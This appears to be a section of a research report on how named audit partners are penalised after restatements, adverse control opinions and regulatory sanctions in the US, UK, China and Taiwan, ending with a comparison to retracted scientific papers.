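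Of those who saw only the firm's name, 76.9% chose to invest in US Technologies, compared with 64.1% of those who also saw the partner's name. Those who saw the partner's name also thought the company more likely to restate its own accounts within three years (6.99 on an 11-point scale, against 5.68), which partly explained why fewer of them invested.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The difference in investment choices is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that seeing a partner's name makes people more willing to invest. The researchers also excluded 68 participants who could not correctly say whether they had seen a partner's name. The result therefore describes people who noticed the name, whereas real investors have to look for it in a separate database.

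Doubt also spread to Electronics USA, which had the same audit firm as US Technologies but a different partner. Its restatement rating rose from 5.66 to 6.62 when partners' names appeared, nearly three-quarters of the rise at US Technologies. Perhaps the names drew attention to the auditors in general. Participants who saw the names blamed the partner slightly more for the restatement but did not blame the firm any less. If real investors react the same way, the partner's colleagues still have a reason to watch one another under a naming rule.

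Real investors at first seemed to ignore partners' names. In *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021) studied the first three years of Form AP. They looked for heavier trading, unusual share price movements in either direction, and changes in the gap between buying and selling prices after firms disclosed their partners. They found little sign of any response, even when the partner had been associated with a restatement.

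But investors may learn little on the day a firm files the form. A partner can lead the same audit for up to five years, so many filings name the same partner as the year before. Investors may also already know about a restatement in the partner's past. Aobdia, Castellani and Paul Richardson instead studied the days around a new restatement. They found that when one client announced a restatement, abnormal returns at the partner's other clients were 0.86 percentage points lower than at other companies affected by the restatement.

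The comparison group matters because earlier researchers had found that a restatement also lowers share prices elsewhere in the industry and at other clients of the same audit firm. A fall at the partner's other clients could therefore reflect the shared industry or audit firm rather than the partner. In an invented example, a software company restates its accounts. Shares in a second software company, which has the same audit firm but a different partner, fall by 0.4%. Shares in a third, which has the same audit firm and the same partner, fall by 1.26%. The industry and the firm are the same in both cases, so the extra 0.86 percentage points must come from something else, most obviously the partner. The study follows the same logic, and the researchers checked that the known effects of a restatement did not explain their result.

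A partner's clients may also share a local audit office, so investors could be doubting the office rather than the partner. The Chinese evidence makes this less likely, because Gul and colleagues found that the effect of sharing an office disappeared once they accounted for the individual auditor. The office was also the same for both groups in the American experiment.

For a company worth $1 billion, 0.86 percentage points is $8.6 million. The reaction was stronger after more serious restatements and at smaller, riskier and less profitable clients, where investors may depend more on the auditor. It appeared at the four largest audit firms as well as at smaller ones, so investors doubted the partner even when the firm was well known.

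Aobdia and his co-authors think earlier researchers looked for the effects of Form AP too soon. This is plausible, though researchers could use the same argument to excuse almost any disappointing early result, and Aobdia advises the PCAOB, which wrote the rule. The difference in timing between the two tests is a better explanation. Investors learn little from a partner's name alone, but it becomes useful when one of the partner's clients admits that its accounts were wrong.

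Research on the PCAOB's inspection reports has produced similar evidence. When an audit firm has very few clients, readers can sometimes work out which company's audit a report concerns. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues used this in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* and found that shares in such companies rose after a clean inspection and fell after a bad one. Shares in companies that readers could not connect with a particular result did not react. American investors seem to care about audit quality when they can tell which company's audit was inspected.

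### Which partners lose clients

Cunningham pointed out in an American Accounting Association briefing that audit committees can now look up a partner's past clients before agreeing to an appointment and ask what caused any restatements. Researchers can see which partners lose clients but cannot observe these conversations.

A 2025 doctoral dissertation followed partners associated with restatements announced between 2017 and 2021. It separated partners who had audited the misstated years from those who had not, and counted partner changes that the rotation rules did not require.

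| | Audited the misstated years | Did not audit them |
|---|---|---|
| Where partner changes increased | At the restating client | At the partner's other clients |
| When | For at least two years | Two years after the announcement |
| Client portfolio as a whole | Worse | Worse |

The losses were mainly at the six largest audit firms. There is modest evidence that partners who had audited the misstated years lost the restating client, but they did not lose their other clients in the same way. In Taiwan, by contrast, a partner's other clients were much more likely to change partner after a restatement. The American partners' portfolios still shrank or got worse overall, perhaps because they won fewer good clients afterwards.

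Partners suffered even when they had not audited the misstated years, which is more surprising. Outsiders may have blamed the wrong partner. Many restatements announced in 2017 or 2018 corrected accounts from before Form AP, so outsiders could look up the current partner but not the one who had led those audits. If this is the explanation, this penalty should shrink as the public records cover more years.

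There are other possible explanations. Correcting old accounts takes a lot of time, which could force a partner to give up other work, although that should happen sooner than two years later. A firm may also choose an experienced partner to sort out a troubled client and then rearrange that partner's other assignments. Or clients may not want a partner who is known for reopening old accounts.

Audit firms can get the blame for a predecessor's mistakes too. Gomez (2021) reports in *Uninvolved* that in about 20% of restatements each year, the auditor in place at the announcement had not worked for the company during the misstated period. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* reports that between 2005 and 2024, an average of 29% of companies with major restatements had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies generally. A new auditor may find errors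 that the old one missed, or a company with bad accounts may have fallen out with its old auditor. In either case, a restatement soon after a change is weak evidence against the new auditor.

Punishing the newcomer is unfair, and it also gives new partners a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. A new partner who finds a mistake in last year's accounts may be tempted to decide that it is too small to matter if insisting on a correction will count against them.

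In *Does a Restatement Damage an Audit Partner's Reputation*, Blush (2024) found that partners who had led the audit from the start of the misstatement until the company announced the correction were more likely to be replaced and had fewer public clients afterwards. Partners who had taken over partway through saw neither effect. This seems to contradict the 2025 dissertation, but the two studies divided partners differently. Blush's second group had approved some of the wrong accounts before the correction, while the dissertation's blameless partners had approved none. A study with a shorter follow-up could also miss the penalty, which the dissertation found after a two-year delay.

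Blush also studied how companies made their corrections. There are three ways:

- **A "Big R" restatement.** The error was material to the accounts already published, so the company tells investors not to rely on them and issues them again.
- **A "little r" restatement.** The error was not material to any earlier year, but correcting all of it at once would distort this year's figures. The company revises the old figures the next time it publishes them.
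- **An out-of-period adjustment.** The error is small enough for the company to correct it in the current year's accounts.

A "Big R" restatement did the most damage to the partner's reputation, and share prices reacted less when a company corrected a material error in a quieter way. Companies were also more likely to choose a quieter method if their partner had been on the audit since the misstatement began. Blush concludes that these partners try to play down their mistakes. Strong audit committees limited their ability to do so.

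The five-year limit offers an innocent explanation for part of this pattern. A misstatement that began and ended under one partner cannot have lasted very long, while errors that outlast a partner have had more time to grow and are more likely to need a full restatement. But this does not easily explain why the strength of the audit committee matters. If Blush is right, a public record gives partners a reason both to do better work and to keep mistakes out of it.

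American companies also avoided auditors with poor records before they could look up individual partners. *Do Clients Avoid 'Contaminated' Offices?* found that local audit offices with more restatements lost market share. *Restatements* found that a firm's other clients were more likely to dismiss it as the number of restatements rose. Some clients may have been reacting to particular partners, whom the researchers could not identify. But the whole firm loses fees when a client leaves, so it has its own reason to deal with a weak partner.

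### How firms discipline partners in private

American firms were moving partners after failed audits long before the public knew partners' names. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *Determinants and career consequences of early audit partner rotations*, studied about 4,000 partner changes at clients of the six largest firms from 2008 to 2014. Changes made before the five-year limit were associated with restatements and with bad results in PCAOB inspections, while the client's debts and performance explained little.

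The link between failures and early departures was stronger at large clients, among less experienced partners, and when the local office was less constrained in choosing a replacement. There was no such link when a partner left because of retirement, promotion or temporary leave, which makes coincidence unlikely.

Gipper and colleagues report that the partners who took over had better records, were more senior and had more time for the work. The partners they replaced went on to have fewer and less risky public clients and fewer audit hours to manage. Their firms gave them lower ratings and inspected their work more often. These penalties did not depend on investors or other companies knowing who the partners were.

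Female partners were more likely than male partners to lose a client early because of audit quality. This could reflect the clients they were given or harsher treatment for the same mistakes. Li, Qi and colleagues found that in China a failed audit was less likely to be part of a wider pattern when the auditor was a woman, so worse work is not an obvious explanation.

Aobdia and Petacchi (2019), in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, also studied a period when partners' names were private. They found that restatements led to partner changes at the restating client and at the partner's other clients. The firms probably made many of the changes at the other clients, which may not have known about the restatement. But firms with ineffective controls over their partners did not replace poorly performing partners, especially those who could bring in large fees. When these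 firms did change partners, the new partner was no better.

An invented example shows why a firm might keep a poor partner. Suppose the partner's clients bring the firm $1.2 million of profit a year. If the firm replaces the partner, it expects to lose $180,000 of that profit a year because some clients will leave. If it keeps the partner, it expects further failures to cost $100,000 a year, so it keeps the partner. Now suppose clients can look up the partner's record, and the departure of those who dislike it would cost the firm another $120,000 a year. Keeping the partner would then cost $220,000 a year, so the firm would do better to replace the partner.

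Aobdia and Petacchi conclude that publishing partners' names may be necessary where a firm's own controls fail. If so, naming would matter most at badly run firms and very little elsewhere, which could help explain why average audit quality hardly changed after Form AP. However, the study covers only the years before naming, and Aobdia's 2024 list of publications still showed it as an unpublished working paper. Researchers could next test whether firms with weak controls began replacing poor partners faster after 2017.

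Firms also inspect a selection of their own audits, but these inspections catch less than they could because partners can prepare for them. Aobdia and Petacchi's *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* found that partners could predict when an inspection was due and which of their audits the firm would choose, and that their teams put extra work into that audit.

Suppose a partner audits four clients and the firm inspects one of those audits. If the firm chooses at random, each audit has a 25% chance of inspection, and the partner has some reason to be careful with all of them. If the partner can guess which audit the firm will choose, the partner gives that one a great deal of attention, and the other three have almost no chance of inspection. The firm spends the same amount on inspections in both cases.

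The earlier version of this research found that the extra work did not improve the accounts, and suggested that it might be wasted. The published version, Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found some improvement in the year of the inspection. Teams went back to their old level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder for the same client in later years after a bad one. That client's accounts then improved, unless the PCAOB had found the firm's inspection programme deficient. An internal inspection can therefore discipline a partner, but the firm learns little about a partner's other audits from a good result on one.

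Firms' private discipline also depends partly on the PCAOB, because its findings are among the events that lead firms to move a partner early. The law requires the PCAOB to inspect firms with at least 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) warned that PCAOB inspectors might be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. If that happens, those firms will have fewer outside findings to act on.

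### What happens to partners who report weak controls

Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors to give an opinion on internal controls over financial reporting at most larger public companies. A partner who issues an adverse opinion tells investors that the client's controls do not work. Managers dislike adverse opinions, but one can result from a very good audit, whereas a restatement usually means that an auditor missed something.

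Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that firms were more likely to reassign a partner who in the previous year had issued any client an adverse opinion. For at least three years, the partner's portfolio also had lower fees and less prestigious companies.

Ho, in *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners who Give Adverse Internal Control Opinions*, gives figures from a 2023 version of the study. It covered audit opinions from 2017 to 2020 and partner changes up to the end of 2021. Clients whose partner had issued an adverse opinion were about 4.4% more likely to get a new partner within a year. The partners' fees also grew differently from those of partners who had issued no adverse opinion:

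| Clients | Average fee per client | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| All public companies | 9% lower growth | 14.7% lower growth |
| Companies that need an opinion on their controls | 18% lower growth | 19.6% lower growth |
| Other public companies | 7.9% increase | 5.7% increase |

For a partner with an average portfolio of $3.27 million in public company fees, 14.7% is about $480,000. These are the firm's fees, and the partner's own pay falls by much less. The partners gained about 10% more clients that do not need an opinion on their controls, but the extra fees did not make up for the loss.

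The size of the penalty matters because a partner can often avoid it by accepting the client's view that a weakness is not serious. Suppose a partner's pay includes 10% of the fees in their portfolio. Losing $480,000 of fees a year for three years would then cost the partner about $144,000. If an overlooked weakness has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the partner $2 million, the expected cost of staying silent is $100,000. The pay share, the chance of discovery and the $2 million are invented, but the example shows how a fairly small penalty for an honest opinion can outweigh a much larger penalty for a failure that may never come to light.

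### Bad work or unwelcome findings

Bakke and her co-authors think that firms are protecting their relations with clients. The penalty was larger when the client receiving the adverse opinion mattered more to the local office. It was also larger outside the four largest firms, where partners probably feel more pressure to keep clients happy. In the 2023 version, it was largest when the opinion was more likely to involve the auditor's judgement. A firm punishing carelessness would have no obvious reason to be hardest on partners in debatable cases, unless it thought they had judged wrongly.

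Bakke and colleagues' results held when they allowed for two other possible explanations. Some partners would have had to leave the client anyway under the five-year rule, and some clients left the audit firm after the opinion, which would automatically reduce the partner's fees.

Another of their findings looks like strong evidence that firms punish partners for breaking bad news. Partners who took over a client that already had an adverse opinion from a previous partner suffered no penalty for issuing another one.

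That finding also fits the explanation that firms punish bad work. A serious weakness in a company's controls may exist for years before an auditor reports it. If a partner issues clean opinions on the controls for three years and then an adverse one, the firm may ask why the first three were clean. A new partner who confirms the weakness has no earlier opinions to explain. *Adverse Section 404 Opinions and Shareholder Dissatisfaction toward Auditors* (2009) recognised that shareholders can take an adverse opinion as a sign that the auditor is too cautious or that the auditor is partly responsible for the weakness.

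Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at partners in their first year with a client, because those partners cannot have missed the weakness in earlier years. If new partners are penalized as much as long-serving ones when they issue a client's first adverse opinion, the penalty is for finding the weakness. If only long-serving partners are penalized, the firm is probably punishing them for having missed it before.

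A firm might also have practical reasons for moving the partner. A client with weak controls needs a lot of attention, so the partner may have to give up other clients. But these partners took on more of the smaller assignments, so they do not seem to have been short of time. The firm may also want someone new to judge the client's accounting. In laboratory experiments, auditors who had reported a serious control weakness went on to accept more aggressive accounting from the client, apparently because they felt they had done their duty by reporting it. A new partner could avoid this problem, but the firm would not need to give the old partner less prestigious work for three years.

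Managers may refuse to keep working with the partner, and the firm may agree to a replacement to save the relationship, even if it does not think the partner did anything wrong. The partner still ends up with worse assignments for giving an honest opinion.

Clients that received no adverse opinion also seem to avoid strict auditors. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, found that local audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly among clients that had not received one. Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses* reports that an office's fees grew about 8% less in the year after it reported serious weaknesses at one or more clients. The data covered 885 offices over 13 years.

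A firm that moves a strict partner may therefore be responding to what its clients want. This is a problem for the idea that reputation acts as a guarantee. Investors may value a partner who exposes weak controls, but managers have a good deal of influence over the choice, and the same record can lead them to choose someone else.

Adverse opinions fell from 16.2% of auditors' opinions on internal controls in 2005 to 4.6% in 2020, according to CFO Dive. Much of the fall may be because companies have had many years to improve their controls. But PCAOB inspectors have continued to find problems with audits of internal controls, and Cowle told Accounting Today, in *Firms remove partners who fault clients' internal controls*, that the effect of adverse opinions on partners' careers could make partners less likely to issue them.

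This evidence does not show that Form AP created the penalty, because the study begins in January 2017, when the rule took effect, and has no earlier period for comparison. Firms could have moved these partners even without a public register. Naming partners could make the penalty worse by letting companies avoid a strict partner in advance. The firms' private records for 2008 to 2014, which Gipper and colleagues used, might show whether partners were already losing clients for this reason.

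Publicly naming partners makes it easier to detect when firms reassign them after adverse opinions. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, suggest that regulators and audit committees watch how firms make these reassignments. Anyone can now see from Form AP that a partner has left a client after two years instead of five. An audit committee can then ask the firm why, and can insist on keeping the partner if the only reason is that the partner annoyed the finance director.

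## What regulators' sanctions do to auditors' careers

American audit firms give partners lesser work after a restatement, and sometimes after an honest adverse opinion, without any official finding against them. A regulator can fine auditors, publish an order describing what they did, and bar them from auditing for a few years or for life. A partner who is refused by a client or dismissed by a firm can still do the same work elsewhere unless a regulator forbids it.

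### American auditors after an enforcement order

*Consequences for Culpable Auditors* (Krishnan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 465 American auditors whom the SEC or the PCAOB named in enforcement actions between 2003 and 2019 with auditors whom neither regulator had named.

| | Named auditors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm within a year | 38–73% | A quarter to a third of that rate |
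| Left the profession, among those leaving one of the four largest firms | 83% | 58% |
| Stayed in public accounting, among those leaving a smaller firm | About 77% | 51% |

A 2023 draft of Ho's *What Are the Consequences of Auditors Subject to Regulatory Enforcement Actions?* gives more detail, though some of its figures differ slightly. A year after the order, 26% of the named auditors from the four largest firms and 43% of the others still worked at the same firm. Auditors were more likely to leave if the SEC had brought the case, and partners were less likely to leave than auditors below them.

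Combining the two versions gives a rough estimate of how many auditors' careers in auditing end after an order. At the largest firms, 74% of named auditors left their firms and 83% of those left the profession, or about 61% of all named auditors there. At smaller firms, 57% left and 23% of those left public accounting, or about 13% of all named auditors there. If auditors in the comparison group, whom no regulator had named, left their firms a quarter to a third as often at both kinds of firm, 11–14% of them would have left the profession at the largest firms and 7–9% at smaller ones. An order therefore seems to end the auditing careers of most named auditors at large firms but few at small ones.

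Named auditors who left a smaller firm were more likely than other leavers to stay in public accounting. Many of the other leavers probably go because a company has offered them a better job. Sanctioned auditors get fewer such offers, partly because a suspension can also rule out accounting jobs at listed companies. But other small firms can still use them on the audits of private companies, and according to Ho, these firms often made them partners.

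In the draft, 79% of those who left the four largest firms took senior or mid-level jobs at private companies. How much they lost depends on what those jobs paid, because a partner who moves to a job with nearly the same pay loses little besides the title.

Fines made little difference. The SEC fined about a third of the auditors it named and the PCAOB about half, with amounts from $10,000 to $50,000, or 7–8% of a partner's annual income. Far more of the auditors, about 90%, were suspended from practising before the regulator, temporarily or permanently. Suspensions lasted two years or less in 34% of SEC cases and 56% of PCAOB cases, and were permanent in about a fifth of each.

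The partner in the first section's example earns £800,000 a year and would earn £300,000 after a public failure. A fine of 7.5% of income would be £60,000, while two years on the lower income would cost about £930,000 and ten years about £3.9 million. Most of the threat therefore comes from the suspension and from what employers do afterwards.

Krishnan and colleagues also searched property records for signs of money trouble. Around the time of the order, named auditors bought and sold property in much the same way as the comparison group. Few can have had to sell their homes, though some may have spent their savings or put off retirement. American partners with more valuable houses do better audits, but they have little reason to fear losing the house to a regulator's fine, and much more reason to fear a court award. The largest usual fine is about 4% of the average house value in the study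 of those partners.

### Publicity, suspension and the firm's decision

An enforcement order publicizes the auditor's misconduct, usually bars the auditor from some of their work, and makes the firm decide whether to keep them. The study cannot separate these effects. Regulators suspended about 90% of the 465 auditors. Only about 46 faced publicity without a suspension, and their misconduct was probably milder.

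Auditors were more likely to leave their firms if the regulator had suspended them, perhaps because they could no longer do their jobs. But the researchers found no strong link between leaving and the length of the suspension. Longer suspensions should have driven out more people, because a firm can find a partner other work for six months more easily than for five years. The researchers also found no strong link between leaving and whether the regulator had sanctioned the firm as well as the auditor. If firms were mainly trying to distance themselves from a disgraced colleague, more auditors should have left when they alone were sanctioned.

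The draft concludes that some firms overlook misconduct because the auditor brings in more than the scandal costs. This is plausible and matches Aobdia and Petacchi's finding that badly controlled firms kept weak partners who could attract large fees. The draft also points out that 95% of corporate executives named in the SEC's accounting cases lost their jobs, a much higher share than among auditors. That comparison is a little unfair, because an executive who helped to falsify accounts has usually done something worse than an auditor who failed to notice.

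To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers would need more cases in which a regulator named an auditor without suspending them, matched with equally serious cases that ended in suspension. They would also need cases of similar misconduct that the firm knew about but no regulator made public, to isolate the effect of the firm's decision. Gipper and colleagues' records show that American firms were already giving partners worse assignments after poor audits when nobody outside the firm knew the partners' names, so some of the 465 would probably have lost work even without an order.

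The results also depend on whom the regulators chose to pursue. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that between 1996 and 2009 the SEC was less likely to name one of the largest audit firms as a defendant, even after controlling for the severity of the violation. When it did bring charges, it was more likely to name individual partners at the large firm than the firm itself. The SEC may have been lenient towards large firms, or the firms may have had proper controls that the partners ignored. In either case, partners at large firms took public blame that their firms avoided.

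The PCAOB had to prove more against an individual than against a firm. According to Gensler (2024), who then chaired the SEC, negligence could be enough to make a firm liable. Under an ethics rule that the PCAOB adopted in 2005, an individual was liable for contributing to the firm's violation only if they had acted knowingly or recklessly. The rule was therefore a weak deterrent to partners who were merely careless.

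### Fines and bans in Britain

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, collects most of its fines from firms. These are the totals before discounts, from the FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026):

| Year to 31 March | Fines on audit firms | Firm fines imposed | Fines on audit partners | Partner fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £47.2 million | 8 | £1.02 million | 9 |
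| 2025 | £14.1 million | 6 | £0.42 million | 5 |
| 2026 | £16.3 million | 6 | £0.96 million | 7 |

In the latest year, fines after discounts totalled £11.8 million for firms and £0.80 million for partners. Before discounts, firms' fines totalled 17 times partners' fines, but the threat to each partner is not necessarily small, because a sanctioned partner pays a personal fine alone, while a firm's partners share the firm's fine.

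The largest case of the year involved BDO, a large accounting firm, and two of its former partners. The FRC (2025) fined BDO £5.85 million after a discount, John Everingham £189,000 and Kevin Cook £90,000. If BDO had 400 partners (an invented number) who shared the firm's fine equally, each would pay about £14,600, a thirteenth of Everingham's fine. The FRC also barred Everingham from all audit work for six years and Cook for three.

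A senior manager at BDO had created false audit evidence and put copies of partners' electronic signatures on audit reports without their permission. BDO's own investigation found 39 such reports between 2012 and 2019. Everingham admitted failing to supervise 21 audits whose reports went out without his authority, and Cook admitted the same for 13. Everingham had also issued ten reports himself without enough evidence.

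BDO's systems made this possible. The FRC found that partners could not use the firm's client records to check which audits were theirs. When a partner left, the firm sometimes reassigned their audits without telling the colleague who was given them. Staff could open, complete and archive an audit file without the engagement partner knowing. In May 2019 a partner discovered a report with an unauthorised copy of their signature. Nobody investigated the manager's conduct, and more such reports followed before BDO suspended the manager that December.

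Supporters of partner signatures expected signing to make partners more careful, but at BDO a subordinate could copy the signature from a file. A track record compiled from those signatures would have credited Everingham and Cook with audits they had barely led. A partner's public record is reliable only if the firm controls who signs, so there was good reason to punish the firm as well as the partners.

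The FRC opened the BDO investigation in July 2020 and imposed the sanctions more than five years later, in September 2025. Cases that it concluded by agreement in 2025/26 had taken 50 months on average, though BDO and one other very large case raised that figure. Such delays weaken the threat. If the loss of income in the first section's example starts after five years instead of immediately, the partner has only five years of income left to lose, and the present value of the loss falls from £3.9 million to about £1.7 million. A partner who plans to retire before the sanction takes effect would lose no audit income and risks only the fine and the embarrassment.

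### What the King & King partner earned and paid

Bans matter more when auditors can earn a lot from a bad audit. King & King was a British firm with six partners and an annual income of about £3.4 million in 2018. Between 2018 and 2020 it accepted 144 audits of companies in the GFG Alliance, a group of steel, aluminium and energy businesses under common ownership. One partner, Milankumar Patel, led all of them. He signed audit reports for 19 of the group's companies in 2019 and 63 in 2020.

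These audits supplied 32.6% of the firm's revenue in its 2020 financial year and 40.9% in 2021. An auditor who depends this heavily on one client may not dare to challenge it. But Patel and the firm looked at each audit separately, found that no single fee exceeded 10% of the firm's income, and concluded that there was no threat to their independence. The FRC called this approach obviously flawed, because the companies were connected. It also found that four of the audits failed to meet other requirements, including those on risk assessment and going concern.

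King & King gave Patel all the profit from the GFG work, which came to £414,202 before tax in 2020 and £463,265 in 2021. The FRC's *Sanctions against King & King and Mr Milankumar Patel* (2026) sets out what he had to pay. The table compares that sanction with his profit, assuming he paid 45% tax on the profit and could not deduct the sanction.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay from GFG work over the two years, before tax | £877,467 |
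| The same pay after tax at 45% | About £483,000 |
| Benefit he had to give up | £288,684 |
| Penalty after a 25% discount | £37,500 |
| Total financial sanction | £326,184 |
| Pay left after tax and the sanction | About £156,000 |

The firm's fine was £70,000, reduced to £52,500 by the same discount. The press notice gives £52,000, but £52,500 is consistent with the total in the FRC's annual review.

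Patel's pay came from all the GFG work, but the FRC's decision covers only four audits, so the £156,000 he kept can't be treated as earnings from bad audits alone. Another partner considering the same work could expect to earn £483,000 after tax and to pay £326,000 if caught. The financial sanction alone would not be enough to deter that partner, even if detection were certain.

Patel is banned from all audit work for three years and must then wait two more before he can apply for Responsible Individual status, which allows a partner to sign audits. If the chance of detection were even, another partner would have to lose more than £965,000 in total when caught to outweigh the gain. The ban and the damage to their reputation would have to account for about £640,000 of that, or £128,000 a year for five years.

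A partner with many other audit clients could lose that much, but one who earned nearly everything from a single group would have less other audit income to lose to a ban. The calculation exaggerates the gain, though, because a partner who turned down the work could have spent those hours on other paid work.

The case also fits poorly with the argument that partners who share a firm's name monitor each other. Patel's colleagues received none of the profit from the GFG audits but shared the damage to the firm's name, so they had good reason to object, but the firm accepted the same flawed test of independence. Perhaps its other partners valued GFG's fees because they helped pay rent and salaries. The public signature did not prevent the failure either, although anyone who looked up the companies' accounts could have seen Patel's name on dozens of reports for one group.

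### The British reform of 2026

Until July 2026, the FRC could either investigate a poor audit formally or agree improvements with the firm in private. Higgins (2026), in *The FRC's revised Audit Enforcement Procedure*, explains that smaller firms in particular had criticised this all-or-nothing choice. The FRC has added a third route, Published Constructive Engagement, in which it agrees improvements with the firm, imposes no sanction and normally publishes the outcome. The firm and, where relevant, the individual auditor must consent, according to Barbour (2026), in *FRC publishes reforms to Audit Enforcement Procedure*.

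The published outcome gives the firm's name, the concerns that the FRC raised and what the firm did about them. The FRC's *Publication Policy* (2026) does not allow the outcome to name the individual auditor or the audited company, or to include details that could identify them. A company choosing a new audit partner therefore cannot learn from this record that a candidate led one of these audits. In the United States, by contrast, Kedia and colleagues found that the SEC was more likely to name partners than to name large firms.

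The effect on partners will depend on which cases take the new route. If the FRC would previously have handled a case in private, publication puts new pressure on the firm without reducing the pressure on the partner. If it would have investigated the case, the partner avoids a possible sanction and the publicity. The numbers are small, so a few cases can matter. Of the 41 cases that the FRC finished assessing in 2025/26, seven went to investigation, six went to private engagement and 28 went no further.

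The FRC also introduced two faster routes that can still end in sanctions. In the Accelerated Procedure, it relies on evidence it already has. In the Early Admissions Process, the firm reviews its own audit on terms the FRC has agreed, and admits the breaches it finds. Either route can increase the discount for cooperation from about 15% to as much as 25%. For partners, the speed could matter more than the discount. In the earlier example, if a ban came after two years instead of five, the value of the lost income would rise from £1.7 million to £2.9 million. That increase is far larger than any discount on a typical personal fine.

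Some respondents to the consultation wanted the FRC to investigate only the firm at first, and to add the individual auditor once there was evidence that they had failed to meet their personal responsibilities. The FRC rejected this in its *Audit Enforcement Procedure* (2026) because British law and auditing standards give clear responsibilities to both. It will keep discussing the question with regulators abroad.

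The request had a reasonable basis. The FRC does not normally name an individual it is investigating, but it acknowledges that when it announces the company and year of the audit, anyone can find the partner's signature on the report. Three of the 14 cases it concluded in 2025/26 ended without any action. Those three took 11 months on average, during which the partners could have lost clients.

Evidence about a partner's own conduct often comes from emails and messages that the regulator obtains only after it starts investigating. If the FRC began with the firm alone, it would depend on the firm to reveal what its partner had done, and the firm might prefer to protect the partner or blame them for everything. In one recent case, a firm deleted an audit team's emails after the investigation began and could not adequately explain why.

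A better compromise might be to investigate both the partner and the firm from the start but delay the announcement. The FRC has partly done this, since it will not normally announce the start of an Accelerated Procedure case. Even so, Penrose Foss, its head of enforcement, wrote in the FRC's annual review that "professional accountability rests with individuals" and that auditors must be ready to explain their use of AI.

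### Licences and damages in China and Taiwan

Chinese regulators punished both PwC's mainland firm, PwC Zhong Tian, and the individuals involved after the firm approved false accounts at the main subsidiary of the property developer Evergrande. The finance ministry found that the firm and its Guangzhou branch had known about material misstatements between 2018 and 2020, according to The Jakarta Post's *China hits PwC with six-month ban and large fine in record penalty* (2024). In September 2024, the ministry and the securities regulator imposed fines and confiscated income totaling 441 million yuan from the firm. The ministry also suspended the firm's business for six months and closed the branch.

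Caixin Global's *PricewaterhouseCoopers Zhongtian faces heavy fines and multiple impacts* (2024) reports that eleven accountants received penalties and four of them lost their licences. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* instead reports that all eleven lost their licences, including the four who had signed the audit reports and seven others who had worked on the accounts. If Caixin is right, the four who lost their licences were probably the ones who signed. Regulators would then have penalised all eleven but ended the careers of only those who signed.

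Suspending the whole firm also harmed partners who had nothing to do with Evergrande. That is unfair to them, but it gives partners at other Chinese firms a reason to monitor their colleagues.

The most important penalties in the Kangmei Pharmaceutical case came from a court. The company's regulatory fine for overstating its cash by 88.6 billion yuan was 600,000 yuan, then the maximum, according to Yicai Global's *Court Rules Kangmei Must Pay Damages*. The securities regulator imposed a much larger penalty, 57 million yuan, on the audit firm. Yang (2021), in *CSRC Fines Auditor GP Certified*, reports that the firm had falsified records of its visits and relied on bank documents that Kangmei had forged.

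The court held the firm and a signing partner liable for 2.46 billion yuan, 43 times the regulator's penalty. According to Mak and Loo (2021), those who controlled Kangmei were also liable for the full amount, but several directors were liable for only 20% of it, or 492 million yuan.

Even under full liability, raising an award beyond what a partner owns gives that partner no further reason to be careful, as in Dye's argument about auditors' wealth. A greater chance of a successful claim would do more to encourage care. Kangmei was the first verdict in a Chinese securities class action, so it may have changed partners' behaviour more by showing that they could lose in court than by the size of the award. Chinese clients also tend to drop auditors after an official penalty, so a signing auditor can lose both savings and clients over the same failure.

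Taiwan's regulator disciplines partners instead of firms. Under Article 37 of the Securities and Exchange Act, it can warn an accountant who makes errors in a public company's audit, suspend them from such audits for up to two years, or withdraw their permission to do them. The accountant's firm can pass the clients to another partner. In a hypothetical case where a suspended partner's clients pay NT$40 million a year in fees and a tenth of that business leaves, the firm loses NT$4 million a year, far less than it would lose if the regulator suspended the whole firm.

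The second signature partly makes up for this. Taiwan's concurring partner can also be suspended, and so has a personal reason to check the lead partner's work even if the firm applies little pressure. In Basu and Shekhar's model, by contrast, the reviewer's only reason to intervene is a share of the fee. The threat of suspension may help explain why concurring partners with clean records limited the damage from weak lead partners in Chi and colleagues' study, though partners with clean records may simply be better reviewers.

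## What happens to named scientists when their findings are retracted

Scientists do not need a licence to publish, so when a finding is retracted, most of the penalty has to come from readers, colleagues and employers. Among groups whose experience has been measured, scientists are the closest guide to what might happen to people who test AI models. These testers mostly publish as researchers, under a list of authors with no signing partner.

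### Retractions and restatements

A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The paper usually stays online with the notice, which normally gives a reason. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) attributed 24% of retractions in a sample of 4,578 retracted papers to misconduct, 33% to plagiarism (including authors' reuse of their own work) and 24% to mistakes.

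Unlike a restatement, a retraction often withdraws what was wrong without replacing it. A restatement also reflects on a company's managers before its auditor, whereas scientists produce the retracted work themselves. Scientists may therefore face larger penalties than an auditor who failed to catch someone else's error.

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that journals retracted 0.041% of 10.5 million biomedical papers between February 2024 and October 2026. About 3% of the American audits in the house-value study led to a material restatement. The two rates cover different periods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a careless scientist is less likely to be caught than a careless auditor.

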